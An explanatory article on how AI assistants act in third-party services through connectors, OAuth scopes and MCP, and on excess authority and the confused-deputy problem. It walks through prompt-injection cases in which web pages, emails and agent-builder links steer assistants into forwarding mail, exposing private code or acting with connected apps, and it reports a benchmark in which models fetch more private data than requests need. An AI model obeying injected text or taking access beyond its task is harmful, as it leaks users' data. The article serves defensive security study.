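# Security of permission boundaries when language models use third-party services and tools

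## How a language model comes to act in another company's service

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot can connect to services that other companies run, such as mailboxes, file stores, calendars, code repositories and business software. Once a user connects a service, the assistant can search and read its contents, and often change them, with that user's permissions. A permission boundary is a limit on what the assistant may do there, together with whatever enforces that limit. Ordinary program code enforces some boundaries, applying the same rule every time. Others depend entirely on how the model interprets what its user wants, and text from a stranger can change that interpretation. Judging how safe a connection is therefore requires knowing which limits are enforced by code and which depend on the model's judgement.

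OpenAI gave ChatGPT its first plugins in 2023. In November 2024 Anthropic, the company behind Claude, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which services offer tools to models. OpenAI adopted it in March 2025. During 2025 the main assistants gained connectors, which are packaged links to an outside service. Claude could connect to Gmail, Google Docs and Google Calendar, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude can now read your emails*, and ChatGPT's paying users could connect to Gmail and Google Calendar. OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps" on 17 December 2025, according to Drio's *What Are ChatGPT Apps?*, which cites OpenAI's help pages. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* now uses "plugin" in a new sense, for a package that can hold several apps along with skills, which are reusable instructions for a task.

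### Tool calls

A language model takes in text and writes text, so it cannot open a mailbox itself. The host application, a product such as ChatGPT or Claude, runs the model and carries out the requests it writes, such as a request to open a mailbox.

OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains the exchange with a weather example. The developer's program sends the model a prompt and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally specifies the arguments it takes. If the prompt asks about the weather in Paris, the model can write a tool call, a short structured text that names the tool `get_weather` and the argument "Paris". The call has no effect until the program reads it and runs its own code to fetch the temperature. The program then sends the model everything again, with the call and its result added. The model writes an answer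 or another tool call, and the loop continues for as long as the task needs.

Every action passes through the host application's code, which can refuse it. This is the arrangement's main advantage. A drawback is that the results return to the same context as the user's request. The context is the text from which the model writes its next words. It also contains the tool definitions, which OpenAI places in the system message, the part that normally carries the developer's instructions. If a tool returns an email from a stranger, that email therefore ends up in the same sequence as the user's request and the developer's rules. Labels mark where each piece came from, but whether the pieces get different weight depends on the model.

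### Who is involved, and what each can check

Most connections involve more parties than the user sees. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the foundation that now looks after the protocol, Tabata (2026) stresses that a typical deployment includes not just a user and an application but also a host application and at least one MCP server, which is the form a connector takes under the protocol. Google's *MCP Reference* describes such a server as a proxy that stands between an outside service and the AI application and translates the service's responses. The connector developer writes and runs this server.

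The user can read the permission request at the start, any approval prompts along the way, and the final answer. The user mostly does not see what the model reads in between, though Claude cites the emails and documents it used.

The host application can monitor more than any other part of the system, because the conversation, the tool calls and the results all pass through it. It can block a call, log it, or hold it until the user approves, but it cannot monitor what happens to data beyond the connector. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) states that the company does not control how outside developers store or retain what their servers receive, and advises customers to treat data sent to a custom server as shared externally.

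The connector developer receives the tool call, a credential, and whatever else the host application includes. ChatGPT, for example, may include relevant parts of the conversation. The developer can use this information to verify the credential and the arguments, but can't tell from it whether the user asked for the call or something in an email prompted it.

The outside service has the same blind spot, although it holds the data and makes the final decision on access. It can check that the credential is valid and covers the operation, and that the account is allowed to access the item. According to *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, Google requires applications that call its Gmail server on a user's behalf to register as AI agents, so it at least knows that a model may have written the request.

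Two of these roles often belong to one company. Google runs its own Gmail connector, and Anthropic, which makes the host application, also made the connector *Claude for Gmail* (2025). But when a small developer builds a connector for another company's service, the user's data pass through a firm the user may never have heard of.

### Authorization with OAuth

A user who gives an assistant their mail password gives it access to the whole account, and can revoke that access only by changing the password. OAuth, a standard much older than today's assistants, lets the user give the assistant a limited credential instead.

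When the user clicks "Connect" in the host application, a browser page opens at the outside service, such as Google. The user signs in there, so the password never reaches the host application. Google then shows a consent screen with the permissions that the application requests. Each permission is a scope, a string that specifies a kind of data and a level of access. In its list of Gmail scopes, Google describes `gmail.readonly` as "View your email messages and settings" and `gmail.send` as "Send email on your behalf." The broader `gmail.modify` covers reading, composing and sending, and excludes only immediate, permanent deletion that bypasses the trash. None of the scopes on the list limits access to particular senders or dates.

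If the user agrees, Google sends the browser back to the host application with a short-lived code. The host application exchanges this code, along with a secret it generated at the start, for an access token. The secret prevents anyone who intercepts the code from redeeming it. The access token is a string that the host application attaches to every subsequent request. The service accepts the token from whoever presents it, so it expires quickly, after an hour in Gmail's case. To spare the user an hourly sign-in, the host application can also request a refresh token, which it stores and exchanges for new access tokens without the user being present.

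OpenAI encrypts stored tokens, creates access tokens only when a call needs one, and discards them almost immediately afterwards. It also keeps credentials out of prompts, so hostile text has little chance of making the model reveal them. These measures protect against theft, but an attacker who can steer the model's tool calls can still misuse a token without seeing it, because the host application attaches it to those calls.

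A grant of access normally lasts until someone ends it. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that the user can disconnect the service in the host application's settings or delete the connection in their Google account. ChatGPT's approval settings change when the assistant asks before using its access, but OpenAI states that they don't change the access itself. Disconnecting stops only future reads. According to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*, chats, saved files and memories that already contain the data remain until the user deletes them.

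### What MCP standardises

OAuth gives the host application a token but doesn't specify what Gmail can do or how to request it. Before MCP, developers had to write that part separately for each pairing of assistant and service. MCP provides a standard format for both. The host application sends a server a `tools/list` request and receives the name, description and argument schema of each tool. To use a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. Google's Gmail server offers thirty tools this way, including `search_threads`, `send_message` and `create_filter`.

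The protocol also covers authorization, up to a point. The relevant chapter of the specification, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), makes it optional. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange messages with the host application directly should take their credentials from the local environment instead. For a protected server on the web, the sequence goes like this:

- The host application sends a request without a token. The server refuses with the error code 401, points to the authorization server that issues tokens for it, and should name the scopes the request needs.
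- The host application should ask the user for those scopes and no others. If the server names none, the fallback is to request every scope on its published list, which the specification intends as a minimal set.
- The user goes through the OAuth steps. The request for a token must identify the server it is meant for, and a server must reject tokens issued for anyone else. It must not pass such tokens along either.
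- If the model later writes a call that the token does not cover, the server should answer with error 403 and the missing scopes. The host application can then go back to the user for a new token that combines the old scopes with the new ones.

Because of the last step, a connection can start with few permissions and gain more as the user's tasks require, but a long-lived connection can also accumulate permissions granted for tasks that finished months ago.

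The specification leaves it to whoever builds the authorization server to decide how it works. The outside service decides how finely to divide access into scopes, as Gmail did with its list. The authorization rules cover traffic between a host application and a server, and they have no field for recording why the model wrote a call.

### One request from start to finish

A user who has connected Gmail through Google's server might type "summarise this week's mail from Anna". Google's test prompt for the server, a question about the last email from someone called Ariel, is nearly the same and uses the same two tools.

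1. The host application assembles the context: its own instructions, the user's sentence, the tool definitions. Code reads the settings that determine whether Gmail is available at all. Which of the available connectors to load may already be a matter of judgement; in the default mode of Anthropic's *Manage Claude’s tool access*, the model picks them according to the task.

2. The model writes a call to `search_threads` with a query such as `from:anna@example.com newer_than:7d`. This is judgement throughout. The model has to settle which Anna the user means and whether "this week" means the last seven days or the days since Monday. The query matters more than it may seem. It is an optional field in Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, and a call that omits it lists every thread outside spam and trash, a page at a time.

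3. The host application's code examines the call. Is this tool enabled, do the arguments fit the schema, has the user asked to approve reads? ChatGPT's business customers can add constraints on arguments, for example a rule that the model may search only for mail from approved senders. Administrators write such rules in advance for everyone, so no rule will reflect that today's task concerns Anna alone.

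4. The host application attaches the access token and sends the call. Code at Google's end checks that the token is valid, that it was meant for this server, and that it carries one of the three scopes that `search_threads` accepts. The search then runs on the account that the token belongs to and on no other. A call with no query at all would pass every one of these checks.

5. Google returns up to 20 threads, unless the call sets another number, with the subject, sender, date and a snippet of each message. The host application adds them to the context. No permission check applies to what the messages say. Google tells developers to screen the content for malicious instructions, with its own Model Armor service or a substitute, but a screen of this sort estimates what a text is up to. It has no list of rights to consult.

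6. The model chooses threads that look relevant and writes `get_thread` calls to fetch their full text. The choice is judgement, and the code checks from steps 3 and 4 run again on each call. A thread is a whole conversation, so other people's replies arrive along with Anna's messages.

7. The model writes the summary. This is judgement again, and no permission check compares the result with the mail or with the request. The user can, by opening the cited emails.

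The permission checks in this sequence all test, in some form, whether this application, with this token, may do this type of operation in this account. They leave the model to judge whether the user wanted the operation, which it does at steps 2, 6 and 7. By step 6, its context includes text written by other people.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user did not give. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or a stranger's reply in one of Anna's threads.

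Suppose such a reply leads the model to call the `forward` tool at step 7 instead of writing the summary. The host application receives a well-formed call to an enabled tool. The token probably permits the action, since the scopes in Google's setup instructions for the server include `gmail.compose` and `gmail.modify`, and both cover sending. The remaining safeguard is to ask the user. By default, Claude asks before forwarding mail, except in "Auto mode", where an automated check replaces most such prompts. Google's server also prompts the user before sensitive actions such as sending, through a form that the host application displays. For host applications that cannot display the form, Google provides a separate address with fewer tools.

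## What a connection grants, and how far it exceeds the task

The request about Anna's mail needed only a few threads, but the token gave access to the entire mailbox. Let G be the authority the connection grants, which is the set of all operations the token permits on every item it reaches. Let N be the authority the task needs, and U the authority the model actually uses while doing it. Excess authority is G minus N.

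Suppose the mailbox holds 20,000 messages, the user connected it with a scope for reading mail, and Anna sent 12 messages this week. G covers reading all 20,000 messages and N covers reading 12, so the excess is 19,988 messages, or 99.94% of the grant. If the model searches loosely and opens 30 messages, at least 18 of them fall outside N. If it opens only the 12 it needs, the user sees no mistakes, but the excess is still 19,988. An assistant's good behaviour on ordinary days is therefore little evidence of how much could be exposed when something goes wrong. An attacker who steers the model chooses U, which can include anything in G that the host application's own checks allow.

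Counting messages captures only part of the problem, because one password-reset email can do more harm in the wrong hands than a thousand newsletters. The grant also covers mail that hasn't arrived yet. At 60 messages a day, a connection that the user forgets about for a year ends up covering more than twice as many messages as it did at the start. Between tasks the model needs no access, so N is empty and all of G is excess.

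The rule of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975, is that a program should hold only the permissions its job needs, so G should equal N. Software held excess permissions long before assistants arrived. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one study that found excess permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used 1% of the permissions they held. Someone could work out N once for a backup program, because its job is fixed, but an assistant's N changes with every request.

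### Connectors in combination

Users approve connections one at a time, and the consent screens don't show that connecting a second service can let an assistant move data between the two. For example, an assistant that can read a mailbox and write to a file store can copy mail into files. With n connectors that can each read and write, data can move from any service to any of the other n − 1, which makes n(n − 1) directed flows. Two connectors allow 2 flows, five allow 20, and six allow 30.

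The number of flows depends heavily on write access. If all five connectors can read but only one can write, four flows remain, all into that one service. The formula leaves out flows within a service, such as forwarding one correspondent's mail to another. A single flow of this kind is enough for exfiltration, which means moving private data to someone who should not have it.

### Why scopes are coarse

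Google's list of Gmail scopes has none that lets an application manage drafts without also letting it send email. The scope for managing drafts, `gmail.compose`, permits both, so a user who wants an assistant to prepare replies but never send them has to rely on the host application's settings. `gmail.metadata` gives access to labels and headers but not the body of the message, which is enough to find Anna's emails but not to summarise them. A few scopes apply only at certain moments, such as "when the add-on is running", but Google made those for add-ons, which are small programs that work inside Gmail.

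Google also sorts its scopes by sensitivity, with reading mail in the strictest class, "restricted", and sending mail in the class below. Developers who store restricted data on their servers, or transmit it, must go through a security assessment. The assessment screens developers but does not narrow the scope they receive.

On GitHub, which hosts code repositories, an application that connects through OAuth must request the `repo` scope to read code in a private repository. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes this scope as full access to public and private repositories, and it includes permission to edit the code and the repository's settings. It covers every repository the user can access. A GitHub App is a narrower alternative that can request read-only access to code and lets whoever installs it choose the repositories.

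In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, a coding assistant connects to GitHub's MCP server with an older type of token that carries the broad `repo` permission. It can then use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in all of the user's repositories. To summarise the open issues in one repository, it needs only two tools, both read-only. If the user has 50 repositories, the token allows roughly 2,000 combinations of tool and repository, of which the task needs two. A token limited to reading that one repository would fit this task exactly, but the user's next request might need write access to fix a failing build, and the one after that might concern a different repository.

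In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that no list of scopes, however fine, could limit an assistant's access to what its task needs. A scope names an operation, such as "transfer money", but a task also fixes the details, as in "transfer $100 to Bob once". A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but it would need a separate version for each combination of recipient and source account, and every added detail would multiply the number of scopes. Some details aren't known when the user grants access. If the task is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the amount is unknown until the assistant looks up the balance. An extension of OAuth lets an application request permission for concrete values, but each call then needs its own approval.

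The argument applies to making G equal N on every task, but it doesn't justify the gaps in today's lists of scopes. One extra scope would separate permission to draft from permission to send, and GitHub's newer type of application already offers read-only access to code.

### How long a grant lasts, and whose account it opens

A grant made for one afternoon's work can still be active a year later, even if its scopes never widen. GitHub Apps, for example, can act independently of any user, and GitHub notes that such an app keeps working after the person who installed it leaves the organisation. Automated builds depend on this, but it also means that the grant does not end when an employee leaves, which is when companies usually withdraw access.

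Companies also have to decide whose account the assistant uses. ChatGPT's business customers can build workspace agents, which are saved combinations of instructions, tools and connections that colleagues share. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business*, the builder chooses for each app whether everyone who runs the agent signs in with their own account or they all share one connection. Agents used in Slack, a workplace chat service, must use a shared connection because Slack cannot pause a run while someone signs in.

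Separate sign-ins keep each person within their own permissions, but a shared connection gives everyone the same G. If the builder set up the connection with a personal account, that G is the builder's own, and colleagues may then read the builder's files or act in the builder's name by asking the agent. OpenAI warns of this repeatedly and recommends a service account, which belongs to a program and holds only the access the program needs. This helps a great deal, but the account has to cover the needs of everyone who uses the agent, so its access still exceeds what any one of them needs at a given moment.

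A grant can also go to the wrong account. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* describes an employee who has both a work and a personal Claude account. The company has approved the Slack connector. The employee adds it while signed in to the personal account, by mistake or on purpose, and approves Slack's consent screen. The personal account can now read the company's Slack. Chats that use this data aren't covered by the company's agreement with Anthropic, including any promise not to train on its data, and the employee can still read them after leaving the company.

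Slack can't warn the employee because it can't tell the two Claude accounts apart. A proxy on Anthropic's servers handles these connections and identifies itself to Slack the same way for every Claude user. Anthropic's systems alone determine which account receives the token. The mistake is less likely in Claude's desktop application, which requires the browser to be signed in to the same Claude account, though an employee can still make the connection deliberately.

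The host application can also distinguish the two accounts, although Bold Security, which sells software that monitors employees' devices, concludes that only the device can. The application can identify both which of its own accounts is connecting and which outside account the user signed in with, and OpenAI already compares them for some apps. If a company has OpenAI restrict its email domain, ChatGPT refuses new connections from any work account on that domain to a workspace the company has not authorised. The restriction is off until OpenAI's support staff enable it, and it leaves existing connections in place.

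### Why editing an agent can be as good as holding its permissions

A shared agent's configuration contains its instructions, tools and approval settings. Suppose a finance team builds an agent with a service account that can read every invoice. A colleague who has no access to the invoice system but is allowed to edit the agent can rewrite its instructions so that it reports the invoices to them. A list of who has accounts in the invoice system would not show that this colleague can get the invoices. The editor may also be able to remove safeguards. ChatGPT's workspace agents ask before write actions by default, but for some apps the builder can change that setting to "Never ask".

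Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (July 2026) shows how much can follow from control over an agent's configuration. It concerns Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots, where developers can add their own code to a chatbot's conversation flow. A company could grant editing rights over a single chatbot, but all chatbots with such code in the same cloud project ran it in one shared environment, which the code could alter. Someone who could edit one chatbot could therefore read the others' conversations and change their replies, for instance to ask customers for passwords.

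According to The Hacker News (2026), only an insider or someone who had taken over a developer's account could exploit the flaw. Varonis reported it in November 2025, and Google released a first fix in April 2026 and completed the repair in June. Neither company knows of any real attack.

Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) describes a weakness in ChatGPT's agent builder that exposed companies to outsiders. When an employee clicked a link containing instructions for the builder, it created an agent in the employee's name that followed the attacker's instructions from then on. The agent could use every app the employee had connected, such as mail, calendar and file storage, with approval prompts switched off. SecurityWeek classes this as a form of cross-site request forgery, an old web attack in which a link makes a signed-in user's browser submit a request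 the user never intended. Zenity reported the weakness on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI removed the link parameter responsible within four days.

Here the attacker began with no editing rights and got the victim's browser to exercise them. The damage then depended on the mail and file connections the employee had set up for other purposes, perhaps months before. Because those connections belonged to the account, a newly created agent could use them too.

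### Models that take more than the request needs

Even with no attacker present, U often exceeds N. *OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models access private data that a request does not require. When a user asks a banking assistant to "check my balance", one tool call is enough, but the model may also fetch the transaction history, the savings account and the card details.

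The benchmark covers eight areas, including banking, healthcare, email and travel, with six tools in each. Two annotators determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request as literally worded, and they agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.91). The researchers then reworded the requests so that each had a precise, a moderately specific and a vague version, all with the same minimal set, for a total of 720 test cases. A program calculates the score by dividing the number of tools the model called by the number in the minimal set, so a ratio of 1 means that the model called as many tools as the task needed.

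| Model | Tools called relative to tools needed |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3 | 1.18 |
| Qwen3.6-Flash | 1.50 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 1.65 |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 1.65 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 1.74 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1.96 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 2.39 |

All seven models exceeded the minimum, by an average of about 0.7 calls per request. DeepSeek-v3 made the fewest extra calls, but it also missed needed tools most often, so it seems to make fewer calls in general.

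The wording of the request mattered most. Precise requests produced almost no extra calls, while vague ones led the models to call 2.7 times the minimum number of tools. A vague request may authorise more, since someone who asks how their finances look may well want to see the savings account. Zhang and colleagues had people judge 340 of the extra calls, and the results partly supported this. People rejected 93% of the extra calls on precise requests, but only 64% on vague ones. Across all requests, they considered 71% unwanted and 12% welcome, and were neutral about the rest.

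Zhang and colleagues explain the pattern by modelling each tool call as a decision under uncertainty. Let θ be the model's estimate of the probability that the task needs the tool, c⁺ the loss from calling it needlessly, and c⁻ the loss from leaving it out when it is needed. The expected loss is (1 − θ)c⁺ from calling the tool and θc⁻ from leaving it out, so calling is better whenever θ is greater than c⁺/(c⁻ + c⁺). If an incomplete answer counts as nine times worse than a needless look-up, the threshold is 0.1, and the model should call any tool with more than a one-in-ten chance of being needed. More tools exceed the threshold when the request is vague.

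The account also fits two other results. Changing how randomly the models sampled had no measurable effect, and the excess grew with the number of tools but levelled off at about 24. However, Zhang and colleagues fitted the account to their data afterwards and offer it as an interpretation, and nobody has observed a model weighing these factors.

They also tried five additions to the prompt. Having the model restate the user's intent before acting did not help, with a ratio of 1.74. Letting it ask a clarifying question lowered the ratio to 1.09, but the models then called only 74% of the needed tools, partly because the benchmark scores a question as calling no tools, whereas a real user could answer it. Prompts named "Explicit Scope" and "Minimization" gave ratios of 1.42 and 1.18, and also led the models to miss some needed calls.

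The best result came from a list of exactly the permitted tools, which gave a ratio of 0.96 while the models still called 95% of the tools they needed. Such a list sets G equal to N, so whoever writes it must already know N. When the researchers added unneeded tools to the list, the models' use of unneeded tools rose roughly in proportion, even without an attacker.

A further method, SelfAudit, has the model justify each planned call from the user's words and then delete the calls it can't justify. On the moderate and vague requests, models using it accessed 43% fewer extra categories of personal data, but the share of needed tools they called fell from 94% to 89%. When asked only to justify their calls, without deleting any, the models found reasons for the extra ones and made more of them.

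These ratios may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude, since all seven models come from other companies. The benchmark also counts tools but ignores their arguments, so a search for Anna's mail and a search that lists the whole mailbox would score the same. It therefore can't detect the kind of excess in the example of the 12 messages.

Skills, the packages of reusable instructions that users install to extend an assistant, can include steps that the user's request never called for. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillScope*, describe a skill that charts a user's hours of focused work, but whose instructions also have the assistant send the report, network settings and the user's command history to an outside Telegram account. They count an action as excessive if the request doesn't authorise it or if the task succeeds without it. By that test, 6,590 of the 68,312 public skills they examined,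 nearly one in ten, exceeded at least one plausible request.

### Grants cut to the task

If scopes can't express N, a service could try to derive N from the task itself. Sharma and colleagues built PAuth, which does this. Their running example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives it.
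2. At each service, a language model translates the text into a short program in a restricted language. This model sees no emails or web pages, so hostile text in them can't reach it.
3. Ordinary code works out from the program which calls the service should expect. Chase expects one transfer to Citi, of a quarter of whatever balance Citi reports, and only if that balance exceeds $1,000.
4. Citi returns the balance, $1,200, with a signature and a record of where the number came from. Chase checks the signature, repeats the calculation and accepts a transfer of $300. If the assistant requests $301, or names another recipient, Chase asks the user.

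An OAuth permission to transfer money would have covered all of these payments. A policy engine that caps payments at $500 would have allowed them too, because a cap set in advance doesn't depend on what the user asked for.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from AgentDojo, a public test suite for prompt injection. They added 634 calls that departed from the tasks, for instance by changing a recipient or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all the tasks and stopped all the added calls. The service stops a call by asking the user, so the protection depends on the user's answer. Translation cost $0.002 to $0.038 per task, which each participating service has to pay.

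PAuth's perfect score on the 100 tasks depends on rewriting 29 of them. In their original wording, only 71 went through without an extra question. The others left out details that the assistant had to find, such as a new colleague's address in a message from Bob to Alice, so the researchers added those details. An assistant could do the same by reading ahead and showing the user the completed task, but reading ahead requires its own access, and hostile text in Bob's message could influence the new wording. PAuth relies on the user to review that wording carefully. The 29 incomplete tasks are more informative than the 634 blocked calls, because a system that rejects anything without an exact match will block nearly every departure from the task. It is unclear how many everyday requests are complete enough to match against. PAuth also reduces privacy, since each service sees the text of the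 whole task, including the parts that concern other companies.

The main objection to working out permissions before a task begins is that users and assistants often can't know what the task will need. Parkinson and colleagues start from this problem and propose elastic least privilege. An assistant begins with a small set of permissions and temporarily adds more as the work requires, up to a limit its owner has set. Each added permission eventually expires, and it draws on a slowly refilling budget while the assistant holds it. The assistant can see how much each permission draws and can give permissions back early to save budget.

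The price per minute is the sum of the weights of the borrowed permissions (in the paper's example, 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering), multiplied by a factor for dangerous combinations. The factor depends on how many of three conditions are present: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change things. It is 1.5 for one condition and 3 for two. The system always refuses a permission that would complete all three. An assistant that has read private data counts as exposed to it for the rest of the session, even after giving the permission back.

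For the failing build, the assistant has already read public issues, which are untrusted text. Borrowing read access to the code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access to a public repository introduces a second dangerous property, which raises the rate to (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. If the assistant borrows read access for six minutes, adds write access for six more, and then returns both, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for repeated requests. Borrowing both from the start for 20 minutes would use 240.

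In a second scenario, hostile text in an issue directs the assistant to collect private code and publish it. The assistant borrows eight private repositories before the budget stops it, and the ban on the third property prevents publication. These figures come from a short simulation with parameters that Parkinson and colleagues chose to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested whether real models respond to the prices. *OVERACT* gives some reason to doubt that they would, since the models it tested used whatever slack they had.

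The budget also protects less than it may seem to. It limits how much authority an assistant holds and for how long, but copying a secret takes seconds, as Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge. In the simulation, the fixed ban was the essential protection, but it would also stop a user who legitimately wants to move private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception. The whole scheme works only if every route to the outside services passes through the component that lends the permissions. A connector that keeps its own broad token would bypass it.

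### Stolen tokens

A service accepts a token from whoever presents it, so a thief who copies one can send requests straight to the service without having to fool a model. Sharma and colleagues note that the service can't distinguish one use of a token from any other use its scope permits. Because the thief's requests never pass through the host application, its confirmations and argument limits can't block them, and its logs don't record them. Training a model to resist hostile text doesn't stop them either.

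Companies that integrate many services are natural targets because they hold tokens for many customers. The proxy that Bold Security describes keeps the long-lived tokens for Claude's web connectors on Anthropic's servers, which keeps them off users' laptops but concentrates them in one place. In Dialogflow, Varonis found that the environment running the chatbots' code gave that code access to tokens for one of Google's own service accounts. Varonis retrieved the tokens by running code, without having to mislead any chatbot. The account had few privileges, which limited what an attacker could do with the tokens, as least privilege is meant to.

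Short-lived tokens, which GitHub Apps use, limit how long a thief can use a stolen token, although a break-in at an integrator may also expose the refresh tokens that produce new ones. An OAuth extension ties a token to a cryptographic key held by the application, so a copied token is useless without the key. PAuth would also help where the outside service runs the check itself, because a thief's transfer would not match any signed task. For services that don't adopt PAuth, Sharma and colleagues suggest a trusted intermediary that checks each call and holds ordinary OAuth tokens on the service's behalf. Anyone who broke into that intermediary could again do everything the tokens permit.

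## The confused deputy: authority used for the wrong party

An attacker who steals a token can use it without the assistant, but they can also succeed without holding the token if they get a legitimately authorized program to use it for them. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's short 1988 essay, *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident roughly eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

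### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler that could write debugging output to a file the customer named. The compiler also wrote statistics on how people used the programming language to a file in its own directory, SYSX, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to files there. The company kept its billing records in the same directory. One customer learned the name of the billing file and entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to SYSX and let the output overwrite the billing records.

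Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected each one. If the compiler refused to write to other directories, customers would lose a useful feature. It couldn't refuse all writes to SYSX, because some people had legitimate access there, and a ban on the billing file alone would leave other sensitive files exposed. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became unsafe only when the staff added the permission for statistics. Nobody could have noticed the problem without examining every case where the compiler wrote a file.

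Hardy traced the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority. The customer's permissions let it write the debugging output, and a permission from Tymshare let it write the statistics. But a request to open a file contained only the file's name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority to use.

The problem can be defined more exactly. Let R be the party whose input leads to a request, D the program that carries it out, and x an operation on a particular object, such as overwriting the billing file. D is a confused deputy when four conditions hold:

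- R has no authority to do x.
- D has authority to do x.
- Something that R supplied causes D to do x.
- Whoever gave D that authority did not intend D to use it for R in this way.

The last condition is necessary because useful deputies routinely do things that their users can't. As Tymshare intended, the compiler updated the statistics file whenever a customer ran it, even though customers had no permission to edit that file. A check on whether the compiler may write to SYSX passes for both the statistics and the billing records.

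In an assistant, D is the host application and its model, and R may be a stranger whose email the model reads. The compiler had two sources of authority, while an assistant working in a mailbox usually has only one, the user's token. However, the assistant's instructions can come from the user or from anyone who writes to the user.

Tymshare tried to solve its problem with a command that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to write to the billing file would have failed under the customer's authority. However, some programs needed more than two authorities, and the system had permissions other than file access. The same idea is harder to apply to an assistant, because a tool call doesn't show whose text led the model to write it.

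### How it differs from theft, takeover and privilege escalation

| Attack | What the attacker gains | Who sends the harmful request | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen token | A copy of the credential | The attacker | Revoking the token |
| Account takeover | Control of the user's account | The attacker, signed in as the user | Recovering the account and ending its open sessions |
| Ordinary privilege escalation | New rights for the attacker's own account | The attacker | Fixing the flaw and withdrawing the rights |
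| Confused deputy | The results of particular operations | The victim's own program | Narrowing the program's authority, or preventing the attacker's input from directing it |

*ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on security researcher Johann Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, counts the confused deputy as a form of privilege escalation. That is right in the broad sense that attackers achieve something their own rights don't allow. But those rights never change, so an administrator who reviews the attacker's account will find nothing wrong with it. The outside service's logs also look normal, because they show the expected application acting for the expected user with a valid token. Revoking the token stops the attack, but it also stops the assistant from using the service, and reconnecting the service restores the weakness.

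Before assistants, the best-known confused deputy was the web browser. A browser stores cookies, small pieces of data that identify a signed-in user to a website. Browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to every request sent to that site, even when a page from another site triggered the request. In Rehberger's example, a hostile page could therefore make the browser change the firewall settings on the user's home router. This attack is called cross-site request forgery. SecurityWeek compared the flaw in ChatGPT's agent builder to this type of attack.

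Websites commonly defend against forged requests by placing a secret value in their own forms and rejecting any request without it. A hostile page can't read those forms, so it can't supply the value. This defence doesn't work for assistants, because the same model writes both the calls that the user wants and the calls that an attacker induces. If the host application attached a secret to every call, the induced calls would include it too.

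Browsers also normally prevent a page from reading another site's responses, so a forged request can change a setting but rarely returns data to the attacker's page. In an assistant, the result of a read goes into a context that still contains the attacker's text, and the model can copy that result into a later call. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* notes that, unlike in attacks on browsers, reads are vulnerable as well as writes. A read-only connection protects a mailbox from changes, but it doesn't keep the mail private if the assistant has another way to send data out.

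### ChatGPT's plugins in 2023

Rehberger demonstrated the complete attack in May 2023, two months after OpenAI announced its first plugins. He used two plugins: WebPilot, which fetched web pages, and Zapier, an automation service that could read the user's mail, files and Slack messages through an OAuth connection. When the user asked ChatGPT to open a web page, text on the page made the model fetch the user's latest email through Zapier and then send a summary of it to the attacker's server in a WebPilot request. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of private data leaving through ChatGPT's plugins.

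Every component worked as designed. WebPilot loaded the address it was given, and ChatGPT sent a valid request to Zapier, which the user had authorised. But there was no boundary to stop text returned by one plugin from triggering a call to another. Rehberger had first noticed the gap when a web page made ChatGPT search for flights through Expedia's plugin, which only wasted the user's time. Anyone who can place text on a web page can attempt the same thing, even if they don't own the page.

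Zapier responded quickly by requiring an authenticated confirmation, so the user has to prove who they are and approve the action outside the model's control. Rehberger noted that a simple link in the chat would have been weaker, because an attacker could have used hostile text to tell ChatGPT to open it.

OpenAI then added a rule that it would reject plugins that didn't enforce user confirmation before taking an action. A reply to Dariel on its developer forum, in *This plugin's service doesn't align with ChatGPT's accepted use cases*, lists the rule and gives Zapier as the example to follow. The rule made each developer responsible for a weakness in how ChatGPT combined plugins. It was also unclear whether the rule covered reading data. If "taking an action" means only changing or sending something, fetching an email needs no confirmation, and loading a web page doesn't appear to need it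 either. Rehberger's demonstration used only those two operations.

Rehberger also doubted that OpenAI was enforcing the rule. According to Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, 51 of the 445 approved plugins used OAuth and so probably acted on a user's behalf. Rehberger tested a few of these and found more that hostile text could misuse. The post doesn't give the number tested, and not all 51 are known to be vulnerable. The most serious example was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub. Through it, a hostile web page could access a user's private code and make all their private repositories public. Rehberger had contacted OpenAI at least four times about such problems, with little result, and some plugin developers never answered.

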